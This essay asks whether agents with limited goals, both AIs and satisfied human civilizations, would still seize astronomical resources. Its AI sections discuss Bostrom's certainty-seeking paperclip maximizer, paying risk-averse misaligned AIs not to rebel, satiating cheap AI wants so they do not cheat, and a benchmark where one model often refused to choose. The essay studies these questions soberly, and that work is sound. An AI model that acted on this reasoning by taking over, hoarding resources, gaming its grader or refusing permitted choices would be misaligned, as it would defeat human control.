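On a linear theory, the comfortable civilization achieves about one part in 10²² of the value of the best feasible future. That fraction compares it only with the best alternative and doesn't measure how good its people's lives are. They could all be happy, wrong nobody and leave the universe far better than if they had never existed.

The figure also doesn't show that they have a duty to expand. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a moral view can assign a number to every outcome without always recommending the outcome with the highest number. A person might agree that the world would be better if she raised six children instead of two, and still deny that anyone may demand it of her.

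Evidence could settle some of the remaining questions. If astronomers found even one civilization that had settled many galaxies, the background would probably be large and the curve nearly straight for anyone who puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, because most of the universe may lie forever beyond the reach of telescopes. A civilization could also learn a lot at home about how much misery it tends to produce, which matters a great deal if good and bad have separate ceilings.

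People can test whether they believe the ceiling applies to the whole universe or only to their own civilization's contribution, though nobody can observe which is true. Beckstead and Thomas hold that good lives in distant galaxies don't make suffering on Earth less important. People who agree don't really believe in a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. They could still believe in a ceiling on their own civilization's contribution, but they would have to accept that following it can mean choosing the worse of two universes.

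## Whether a limited goal limits the resources spent on it

A civilization whose wants a single star could satisfy can still gain from having more stars. It can never be entirely certain that it has what it wants, and more resources can usually make it a little more certain. Suppose satisfying a want is worth 1, and a civilization with R stars has a 1/(R + 1) chance of having failed without noticing. The expected value is then R/(R + 1), which rises with every additional star.

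### A million paperclips

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't rule out that it miscounted, or that its memories of making them are false. If it cares only about the chance that it has succeeded, another inspection is always slightly better than stopping. Inspections take sensors, computers and energy, so the AI keeps building more equipment. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about the book, uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for this outcome, in which an AI harms humanity by turning most resources into equipment for a goal that looks modest.

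Bostrom had already given a version with 32 paperclips in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), in which the agent keeps acquiring resources only if doing so has no relevant downside for it.

A numerical example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, which starts with a one-in-a-million doubt that it has succeeded. Each check, along with any repairs that follow, halves the doubt. The first check adds 5×10⁻⁷ to its chance of success, and each later check adds half as much as the one before. If checks carry no penalty, the AI never stops. If each check subtracts 10⁻¹², a trillionth of the goal's value, the AI makes the nineteenth check, which adds 1.9×10⁻¹², but not the twentieth, which would add only 0.95×10⁻¹². An AI that began with a thousand times as much doubt would make only ten more checks.

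Even if checking had no downside for the AI, it might not check forever. Bostrom notes that, in formal models of decision-making, information that will never affect a decision has no value, so a check helps only if it could lead the AI to fix something. The halving also requires that each check could catch mistakes the others missed. If the AI worries that its senses are faulty, it will learn nothing new by inspecting again with the same senses. And an AI that stored its chance of success as an ordinary 64-bit number would round it to exactly 1 after 35 checks and see no further gain. Its designers could easily remove this limit by having it store its chance of failure instead.

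### Resources as a means to almost anything

Resources can be useful for more than increasing certainty. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

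He applies the thesis to a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to strengthen the planet's defenses. Both uses have steeply diminishing returns, but he thinks it might keep acquiring matter indefinitely because doing so keeps getting easier.

Impatience would not stop the expansion either. An agent that cares less about the distant future puts a low value on stars it will reach in 100 million years, but it puts an equally low value on whatever it must give up then to send the probe.

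Bostrom allows exceptions. Expansion may take too many resources for an agent that can't build efficient probes, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken the stars. He also lists reasons why a superintelligence with no rivals might decline to develop a technology, and they apply to probes too. It might have a final value that forbids the technology, have made a binding promise, or fear that the technology would threaten its own stability.

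### The break-even condition

Let G be the value of achieving the limited goal. Expansion raises the chance of achieving it by g, through more checks, better plans or stronger defenses. It also lowers the chance by h, because probes may malfunction, rebel or provoke someone. Let c be the value of everything else the agent gives up. Expansion is worthwhile if

(g − h) × G > c.

The calculation for a civilization that expands out of fear has the same form, with survival as the goal.

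If the agent must spend resources on each star separately, it stops at the first star that isn't worth them. How soon it stops depends on how quickly its doubt shrinks. The table assumes a starting doubt of one in a million, no risk from expanding, and a goal worth 1.

| Cost of each star | Stars taken if each one halves the doubt | Stars taken if halving the doubt takes twice as many stars |
|---|---|---|
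| 10⁻¹² | 19 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 46 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 146 | 10²² |
| Nothing | all | all |

If each additional star halves the agent's remaining doubt that it has met its goal, the agent will take only nearby stars unless there is no penalty at all for taking more. If it must double its territory to halve that doubt, a penalty of 10⁻⁵⁰ per star is small enough for it to take the whole reachable universe.

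The energy needed to reach each star can discourage an agent with a limited goal from expanding, but self-copying probes weaken this limit. The agent uses its own energy only for the first launch, so it compares that energy with the gain from all the stars together, which could be as large as its whole initial doubt about meeting its goal. On Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, a doubt of one in a million is far larger than the share of its energy that the launch would use.

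An agent with a single goal has no other use for anything, so c is zero. Only h, the danger that expansion poses to the goal itself, can hold it back. The agent would start with the safest ways of reducing its doubt. After nineteen checks at home, at most two parts in a trillion of doubt would be left for a fleet to remove. It is hard to believe that anyone could send self-copying machines across a galaxy with less than a two-in-a-trillion chance of spoiling the result.

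Bostrom's argument is therefore weak for a goal that an agent can finish, such as making a million paperclips, if the agent can check its work at home. It is stronger for a goal about the future. An AI that must ensure that a million paperclips still exist in a billion years can't be sure it will succeed by counting them today, because something might destroy them later. The comfortable civilization wants its good life to continue, so most of its doubts are also about the future.

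### Stopping at good enough

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of AI domination project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". *Superintelligence 12* quotes him as an alternative to Bostrom's view. His point is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a desire for power. But Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, and his paperclip maker takes over the world to be sure it has made the right number of paperclips, not because it wants to dominate anyone.

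A better reply is that the paperclip maker is a very odd agent. Commenters who discussed the book on the post pointed out that people have many goals and limited time to think. An agent that also wanted to write poetry would have to give up some poetry to recount its paperclips, so c would be above zero. Having several goals stops the pointless checking, but it leads to restraint only if all the goals are limited. If the agent wanted as much poetry as possible, it would stop counting paperclips and use the stars to make more poetry.

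Another reply is that agents don't have to maximize. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. An AI that accepted a 99.9999% chance of success could stop as soon as it had made its paperclips.

A satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, might still use vast resources. Suppose one plan is to stop immediately, and another is to convert a galaxy into inspection equipment to become 99.9999999999% certain that the goal has been met. Both are good enough, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer the modest plan. It also gives the AI no reason to avoid building a maximizer to do the job or turning itself into one, which makes satisficing unstable.

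Most satisficers would probably stop anyway, because stopping is the easiest plan to think of. For a stronger guarantee, designers could tell the AI to choose whichever acceptable plan uses the fewest resources. That makes it a maximizer again, now trying to save as much as possible, and how well this works depends on how it measures resources. If it counts only the resources it uses itself, it could persuade others to do the inspecting with theirs.

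### Penalties and deadlines

Designers could also penalize side effects. One commenter proposes telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. Others suggest limiting its energy, its working area or how much certainty it may seek. Such a penalty raises c, so the AI would stop once the penalty for taking another star exceeded the gain.

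Designers of the penalty have to decide what counts as a disturbance. If only the matter and energy an AI uses count, a tiny probe that watches every star and blocks every newcomer incurs almost no penalty. If every change in the world after the AI starts work counts, the AI has a reason to stop people from changing things. Designers could instead penalize only differences from how the world would have gone without the AI, but the AI would have to be good at predicting that.

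A deadline may be a simpler way to limit an agent's reach. If an AI has to make a million paperclips by Friday, nothing it does on Saturday can affect whether it succeeded. It might still grab whatever it could before Friday, but other stars would be far out of range. With ten years, it could benefit only from resources within five light years, because a round trip to anything farther would take too long, and the only other stars that close are in the Alpha Centauri system.

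Limits in space are weaker, since an agent that cares about one planet can use the rest of the universe to protect it. A repeating goal, such as making a million paperclips every year, falls in between. An AI with this goal can't improve past years, and seizing the Earth might provoke resistance that ruins the next one. But it always has future years to protect, so it may still want defenses.

### Paying an AI to be content

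Even if AI developers cannot control what an AI wants, they might be able to control how much it is willing to risk for more resources. Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* raises this idea as an alternative to specifying an AI's values exactly, because early systems would not yet have the concepts needed to express their designers' preferences.

*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Salamon on joint work, describes an AI that values copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum n. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, it prefers the gamble. If n is far larger than that, the AI will bet on strange physics. A 10⁻²⁰ chance that some unknown law allows 10²⁰⁰ copies is worth 10¹⁸⁰ copies on average,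 more than ordinary matter could provide. Salamon suggests that this AI might still be cautious about ordinary resources, since owning a trillion times as much of the universe would not make its physics experiments a trillion times better.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, develops the idea into a proposal for AI companies. It begins with a misaligned AI that has linear values and a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If failure would leave it with nothing, only an offer of more than half the universe would persuade it to cooperate. That would be an enormous amount to give up, and handing it over could help the AI seize the rest. The AI might also not believe the offer.

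Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion, in which the value of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

With α at 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63, $1,000 is worth 0.99995, and the whole universe is worth 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability s and its developers would keep a promise of payment with probability t. Rebelling is worth s, and cooperating for x dollars is worth t × u(x). The AI will cooperate if x is more than 100 × ln(t/(t − s)).

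| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of getting paid | Payment that wins over the risk-averse AI | Payment that wins over the linear AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | $71 | 51% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | 91% |
| 98% | 99% | $460 | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | no sum is enough | no share is enough |

If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 amounts to a wage of about ten cents a day. Developers would not need to set the AI's risk aversion exactly. With α at one in a million, the payment in the second row rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a superintelligent worker could easily earn back. But an AI that is too risk-averse might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

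The ceiling is essential because, without one, some prize would always be large enough to make the AI rebel. Forethought also chose this function because it makes an AI's attitude to a gamble independent of its wealth. An AI with logarithmic value would accept larger gambles as it got richer.

### Objections to relying on caution

A risk-averse AI would still like to have the universe. An AI sure of getting $800 would already have 99.97% of all the value it could get from resources, but it would take over if its chance of success were above 99.97%. Forethought accepts that payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. It hopes developers can make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could admit to being misaligned and help make their successors safe.

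A reader of Forethought's newsletter worries that this would remove the warning shots, since misaligned AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply is that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide similar evidence without the damage.

Someone other than its developers might try to hire the AI. Forethought answers that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that a stranger will pay it anything, the stranger can't hire it even by offering the whole universe. This protection depends on the developers having a better reputation than the stranger.

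A risk-averse AI would also care intensely about avoiding disasters, and might take over to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that wants blue paperclips, hates red ones, and faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe, so rebelling with a 50% chance of success would cut the risk to 10%. Cooperating would leave the risk at 20%, but the AI would have a 51% chance of being paid, and could then soften the catastrophe by making blue paperclips. The chance of an unsoftened catastrophe would be 9.8%, slightly lower than if it rebelled, so the AI cooperates.

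This works only if payment can make up for part of the harm. An AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse useful orders that slightly raised the chance of a terrible future, or try to drive humanity extinct to prevent one. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

They also think a clever AI wouldn't reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything, because these preferences are consistent and can't lead the AI into a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Some cautious agents would accept a gamble if they could repeat it many times, but an AI with constant absolute risk aversion would reject the whole series if it would reject each gamble on its own.

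### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) starts with wants an AI may already have, such as the desire for a high score from the program that grades its work, even if the score has no further effect. Developers could grant the score using almost no resources, while withholding it could give the AI a reason to cheat. The post compares such wants to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly.

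The proposal is for developers to give an AI nearly every cheap thing it wants, as long as nobody catches it undermining them. The developers might first look for a reward that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the best cheap outcome it can imagine. An AI that trusted them to keep providing that reward would rebel only if it were almost sure of winning.

Some of an AI's wants may take many resources to satisfy, however. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% wants that take few resources to satisfy and 10% ambition. Once those wants are satisfied, ambition may direct nearly everything the AI does, although it would still be afraid of losing its rewards. The same could happen to a civilization that has met its everyday needs and has one goal left that requires more stars.

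Finding out what an AI wants is also hard. When the post's author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, it generally denied having hidden preferences of this kind. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose. The author doesn't assume the denials are true, since a model might think that admitting to such wants would count against it.

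### How real agents behave

Humans are poor evidence about whether an agent would check forever, because checking always takes time they could spend on something else. Experiments on AI are more useful, though so far they have mostly involved hypothetical bets.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, less than its average payoff of 10. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral in their setup. They think newer models are more likely to work out the average payoffs and pick the higher one. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

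If most new models value resources linearly, they are moving away from what Forethought recommends. But Mikaelson and colleagues mostly tested gambles with even odds, whereas a takeover might offer a tiny chance of an enormous gain. They also did not separate dislike of risk from having little use for more resources, so their results are poor evidence of whether a model would stop acquiring them.

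*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each coin toss until the coin lands heads. The expected prize is infinite, yet most models bid only small amounts to play, as people do. The paper warns that a model may have learned that sensible answers to such questions are small numbers, in which case its bid would be weak evidence of how it would act on a real opportunity.

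Forethought reports that in its initial experiments on language models, risk aversion trained at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and then testing them with prizes of up to $100,000, but nobody can safely test them with a real chance to take over the world.

The certainty-seeking argument would be easier to test. Researchers could give an AI agent a task it can finish, free computing power and no deadline, and record how much computing power it uses after finishing. They could then add a tiny penalty for each further check. Bostrom's maximizer would go from checking endlessly to stopping after a few dozen checks, while a satisficer would stop early in both cases.

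Seeing one agent stop would not show what else it wanted, or whether it would also stop when more resources could protect what it had made. To find out, researchers would have to give it something to keep, uncertainty about future threats, and a way to expand that took few resources and carried a small risk. If it expanded only when the protection outweighed that risk, its limited goal would not limit the resources it used in a universe where safe probes were possible.

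## Whether human wants are satiable

The comfortable civilization depends on its members reaching a point where they have enough. To find out whether real people ever reach that point, researchers have used surveys and looked at lottery winners and millionaires, but nobody they studied had resources on the scale of a star.

### Keynes's two kinds of need

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only if meeting them would raise them above others. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, because as everyone gets richer it takes more to stand out. He expected people to meet their absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that they would then rather spend their energy on things other than earning money.

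Keynes supposed that people would be eight times better off on average within a hundred years, which requires growth of about 2.1% a year. He thought they would then need to work only about 15 hours a week. Growth in rich countries has come close to this rate, but workers there still average roughly 30 hours a week. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then.

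If most of the gains went to a minority, many workers never had the choice Keynes expected them to make. Others may enjoy their jobs, or work long hours to keep up with their neighbours. Still, many people could work far fewer hours and afford a 1930 standard of living, but choose not to, so an eightfold increase evidently isn't enough for them. That doesn't show that no increase would be enough. Bostrom and colleagues put the point of near-satisfaction at six doublings of the 2018 economy, and eightfold growth is only three doublings.

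### How much money an ideal life needs

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 participants in 42 samples from six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and then choose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The eight prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and the top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Participants were told that every prize had the same chance of being won. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that the researchers used a lottery so that people wouldn't think about the long hours or crimes it might take to get rich.

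In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. The share who chose the top prize ranged from 8% to 39% by country. In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less. Most people in the United States wanted about $100 million or more, according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*

The people who chose $100 billion tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept inequality and put more emphasis on the group. Almost 40% of Indonesians chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20% of people in the United Kingdom. A country's level of economic development made no difference, although one might expect unlimited wants to be rarer in rich countries if wants simply levelled off with wealth.

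Because the odds were equal, someone who chose $10 million gave up another $99.99 billion and got nothing in return. Nobody whose value function keeps rising would do that, even if it rises as slowly as R/(R + 1) does near its ceiling. The argument that a satisfied civilization would leave the stars alone is strongest if another star adds no value at all, and these answers are some of the best evidence that people's wants can work that way.

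But the choice was hypothetical, and people may have picked a modest prize because they thought a good person would, or because they feared that great wealth harms families. People with that fear would be avoiding a drawback of wealth, and might still have a use for the money.

Their answers also suggest that personal wants are small compared with a star's output. If each of the comfortable civilization's hundred billion members had $10 million and lived on a 5% return, they would together spend about $5×10¹⁶ a year, less than that civilization's total output. If each had $100 billion instead, and energy use grew in proportion to spending, they would need less than a millionth of the Sun's output. This calculation leaves out that much of what billionaires buy today is other people's labour, which machines would have to supply if everyone were a billionaire.

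Economists who disagreed with the 2022 study pointed to Richard Easterlin's analysis of American surveys from 1975 to 1991. Participants said which of ten desirable goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they owned and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as people's incomes rose, they kept wanting about two more goods than they had.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the data for all 11,865 participants, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain reports reviewers' objection that a list of ten goods can't include everything a person might want, which is a fair criticism of both analyses. Bain answers that the same surveys also included general questions about wealth,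 and that only about half the participants wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so wants seem to depend partly on the society people live in.

### Income and happiness

People may misjudge what would satisfy them, so another approach is to ask whether richer people are happier. Researchers distinguish life satisfaction (how people judge their lives) from emotional wellbeing (how they feel from day to day).

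*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) is based on more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans from 2008 and 2009. Interviewers asked people whether they had felt happy, enjoyed themselves, smiled often, worried or felt sad during much of the previous day. Emotional wellbeing rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year, while life satisfaction kept rising beyond that.

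Later researchers disagreed about whether there was a plateau. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within them, and found no point at which higher income stopped being associated with greater wellbeing. Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, did find one in a worldwide Gallup sample of more than 1.7 million people, at $95,000 for life satisfaction and $60,000 to $75,000 for emotional wellbeing. The turning point was higher in richer regions, as one would expect if people compare themselves with those around them.

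Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a phone app to ask 33,391 working Americans at random moments, "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a sliding scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1.7 million answers, reported well-being rose steadily with the logarithm of household income, with almost the same slope below $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110).

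Killingsworth thinks the earlier plateaus came from the yes-or-no questions. In both studies that found a plateau, more than 70% of answers from even the poorest group were already at the highest possible level of positive feeling, which left little room for richer people to score higher. His own sample wasn't representative, because people chose to take part, but its spread of incomes closely matched the American census.

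Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and found both patterns (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). For the least happy 15% or so, happiness rose quickly with income up to $100,000 and hardly at all after that. They suggest that heartbreak, bereavement and depression may be among the miseries that a high income can't relieve. In the middle of the distribution, happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

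These effects are small. The median person with a household income of $250,000 scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the median person with an income of $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, about a fourfold difference in income had as large an effect as a weekend and less than a third as large an effect as a headache.

None of these comparisons shows that money causes happiness, since happier people may earn more. Lotteries provide better evidence because chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the difference lasted for over a decade without fading. So extra money seems to help people who already live in a rich country,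 although lottery prizes are too small to show whether this holds for wealth on the scale of a planet.

### Why the logarithm has no ceiling

If happiness rises in step with the logarithm of income c, it equals a + b × ln(c), where a and b are constants. An extra dollar then adds about b/c, which is ten times as much for someone on $20,000 a year as for someone on $200,000. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* plots the same data against dollars, where happiness rises ever more slowly, and against the logarithm of income, where it rises in a straight line.

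Each extra dollar adds less, but there is no ceiling, because every doubling of income adds the same amount. On the 2023 figures, a five-point gain takes about 17 times the income, so a one-point gain takes a raise of about 75%. Someone on $250,000 would need about $70 million a year to gain ten points, and about 280 times that to gain another ten.

The straight line can't go on forever on a scale that ends at 100. If a person's income grew in proportion to the number of stars their civilization used, going from one star to 10²² would add about 90 points, more than almost anyone has left on the scale. Either the line would bend, or people would be much happier than "Very good" with no way to report it. A survey with a fixed top score can't show which of these would happen.

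### Millionaires and billionaires

Ordinary surveys include few very rich people, and studies that focus on this group find modest gains in happiness. Diener, Horwitz and Emmons (1985), in *Happiness of the Very Wealthy*, wrote to 100 of the richest Americans on the *Forbes* list. The 49 who replied, each worth more than $125 million, were only modestly happier than 62 people chosen from telephone directories in the same areas. None of the respondents thought money was a major source of happiness.

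*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) reports on two samples of about 2,000 millionaires each, from 17 countries. In the first sample, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across four bands of wealth, from $1.5 million to over $15 million. In both samples, only people with more than about $8 million to $10 million were measurably happier than the least wealthy millionaires, and the difference was small.

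The millionaires in the second sample also said how much more money would raise their happiness by one point out of ten. The most common answer was that no increase would (37%), followed by twice their present wealth (22%) and 50% more (18%). The pattern was the same whether they had $1 million or more than $10 million. Logarithmic value implies that people will want the same multiple of what they have, however much that is. Macmillan Learning's *Wealth, Well-Being, and Generosity* describes something similar at lower incomes: people on $40,000 tend to think $80,000 would make them feel wealthy, while people on $80,000 say they would need substantially more.

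The large group who answered "no increase" may be satisfied, or they may think no realistic sum would be enough. Donnelly and colleagues say the question can't distinguish between the two.

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared these wealthy people with 33,269 ordinary Americans and found no sign of a plateau. The wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, people earning around $100,000 about 4.6, and people earning about $15,000 just above 4 (BNN Bloomberg, *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*, 2024). The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. Killingsworth, who published the study himself, cautions that it doesn't prove that money causes happiness (Knowledge at Wharton, *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*).

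Another problem with the comparison is that the larger wealthy group, Donnelly and colleagues' first sample, had a median income of only $100,000 to $149,999, yet was far more satisfied than the Americans with similar incomes in Killingsworth's sample. Their savings might explain the gap, but so might the countries they lived in, how they were recruited or the wording of the question. Within Donnelly and colleagues' sample, satisfaction differed little between the lowest and highest bands of wealth. The evidence that happiness keeps rising steeply among the rich therefore comes from comparing different surveys, while the evidence from within one survey suggests a slower rise.

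### The condition for a ceiling

Economists usually describe diminishing returns with the function

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η),

where c is what a person consumes and η (the Greek letter eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When η is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, and ln(c) takes its place. The value of one more unit is c^(−η). If η is 2, for example, someone who becomes ten times richer gets a hundredth as much from the next unit as before.

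The function has a ceiling only if η is above 1. Below 1, the exponent 1 − η is positive, so u grows without limit as c grows. Above 1, the exponent is negative, and u is a negative number that approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it. With η = 2, u is −1/c. Raising consumption from 1 to 10 then raises u from −1 to −0.1, and any further increase in consumption adds less than 0.1.

The table shows how much a person gains from multiplying their present consumption. One unit is what their present consumption would be worth if every dollar counted as much as the last. If value were linear in consumption, a tenfold increase would add 9 units.

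| η | Gain from 10 times as much | Gain from a million times | Gain from 10²² times | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2,000 | 2×10¹¹ | none |
| 1 (logarithm) | 2.3 | 13.8 | 50.7 | none |
| 1.01 | 2.3 | 12.9 | 39.7 | 100 |
| 1.26 | 1.73 | 3.74 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

If η is barely above 1, the ceiling is so high that it makes little practical difference. At η = 1.01, a person who became 10²² times richer would still get only 40% of the possible gain. At η = 1.26, multiplying consumption by ten provides 45% of the possible gain, and multiplying it by a million provides 97%.

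One way to estimate η is from people's attitudes to risk. Imagine a coin toss that doubles your lifetime consumption on heads and cuts it on tails. You should accept a cut of up to half if η is 1, up to a third if it is 2, and up to almost two thirds if it is 0.5.

Published estimates of η fall on both sides of 1. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) reports a laboratory experiment in which people chose between lotteries for real money. Typical choices fitted values of about 0.3 to 0.5, though people became more cautious as the stakes rose. *Risk Aversion at the Country Level* (Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo, 2015) used reports of wellbeing from 75 countries and found values close to 1. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) got 1.26 from happiness surveys. *The elasticity of marginal utility of consumption* (Evans, 2005) used the income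 tax rates of 20 rich countries to infer what value their governments seemed to assume, and arrived at about 1.4.

Killingsworth's straight line corresponds to an η of 1, if a point on his scale is worth the same wherever it falls. On the same assumption, η is above 1 for the unhappy people whose happiness levelled off in the 2023 reanalysis, and below 1 for the happiest, whose happiness rose faster than the logarithm of income. The assumption is doubtful, because people may need a much larger improvement in wellbeing to move from 9 to 10 than from 5 to 6. If so, their true wellbeing could rise faster than their answers do, and η would be lower than the surveys suggest.

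The laboratory estimates have a different weakness. Someone who earns $50,000 a year has almost no reason to be cautious about a $20 bet, whatever their η, so small bets reveal little about how they would value a thousandfold increase in wealth. Methods based on large income differences mostly put η between 1 and 1.4. That range is consistent with human value having no ceiling, but also with a ceiling that a rich person would get much of the way to with ten times today's consumption.

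### Status

Relative needs would remain even if η were high. *Income and Well-Being* concludes that both absolute income and income relative to others reduce negative emotions, but that only relative income increases positive ones. If so, making everyone richer would not increase positive emotions. But *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that people's feelings improved over time as their country's output grew. Its multi-item questions leave more room to record improvement than the yes-or-no ones, but the researchers don't claim that growth caused the change.

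Status can make people want unlimited resources even though the value of status has a ceiling. Suppose two families in the comfortable civilization each care only about their share of the stars the two own. If each has r stars, each has a half share. One more star would raise a family's share by about 1/(4r), so each always has a reason to take more. But if both expand to a billion stars, each still has half, and by their own measure they would have been exactly as well off if both had stopped at one star.

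A civilization whose members understood this could agree to limit how many stars each of them takes, as countries sometimes agree to limit weapons. Its members could also compete over things that don't require stars, such as chess titles or the admiration of friends. The danger is that some members might break the agreement, since anyone who secretly took a second star would gain a lot of status once the others found out.

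### Whether rich people become altruists

A person whose own wants are satisfied may turn to helping others, and the good she can do for them might have no limit. For example, a woman who spends $50,000 a year on herself might value an extra dollar spent on strangers at a thousandth of an extra dollar spent on herself. If the value she gets from her own spending grows with its logarithm, and every dollar she gives to strangers is worth the same to her, then as she gets richer she will spend up to $50 million a year on herself and give away the rest. Beyond that point, another dollar spent on herself would be worth less to her than a dollar given to strangers.

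If η is 2, she reaches that point at about $1.6 million a year. The more easily people are satisfied, the sooner they give, so satiable personal wants can lead to more expansion if the extra money goes to settling stars with happy strangers. If a hundred billion people each kept $50 million a year, they would use about two billionths of the Sun's output. Everything else the civilization could ever collect would go to altruism, even though its members care a thousand times more about themselves.

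The calculation depends on whether altruism has constant returns. It does for total utilitarians. Other people give to relieve particular problems, such as hunger or a disease, and may stop when those problems are gone. Some give mainly because giving feels good, and that feeling may depend little on whether they help a million people or a billion.

Evidence on whether wealth makes people more altruistic is mixed. In Bain's survey, people who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use it to help people, but they ranked helping others no higher among their values. The millionaires who replied to Diener and colleagues thought money increased their happiness when they used it to help others. More than 200 very rich people have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth. But American donations have stayed at roughly 2% of national output for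 decades, according to Giving USA's annual estimates, while Americans' average income has more than doubled. If satisfied wants led automatically to altruism, that share should have risen, though very few Americans may yet be rich enough to run out of uses for their own money.

### From dollars to galaxies

All of this evidence comes from people on one planet who live for about 80 years, and the sums of money involved differ by a factor of ten million at most. Going from one star to 10²² stars adds 22 more powers of ten, and estimates of η that differ by a tenth give very different results over such a range.

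Money also buys things that stars can't provide. Part of the appeal of being a billionaire is that other people are poorer, and giving everyone a galaxy would not give anyone that advantage. On the other hand, people can't want things they have never heard of. Nobody in Keynes's Britain could have listed antibiotics or a video call to Australia among their needs, and someone who chose $10 million in 2022 had in mind a life that is possible now. If engineers could offer new senses, a life of ten thousand years or a much greater capacity for happiness, $10 million might no longer pay for that person's ideal life.

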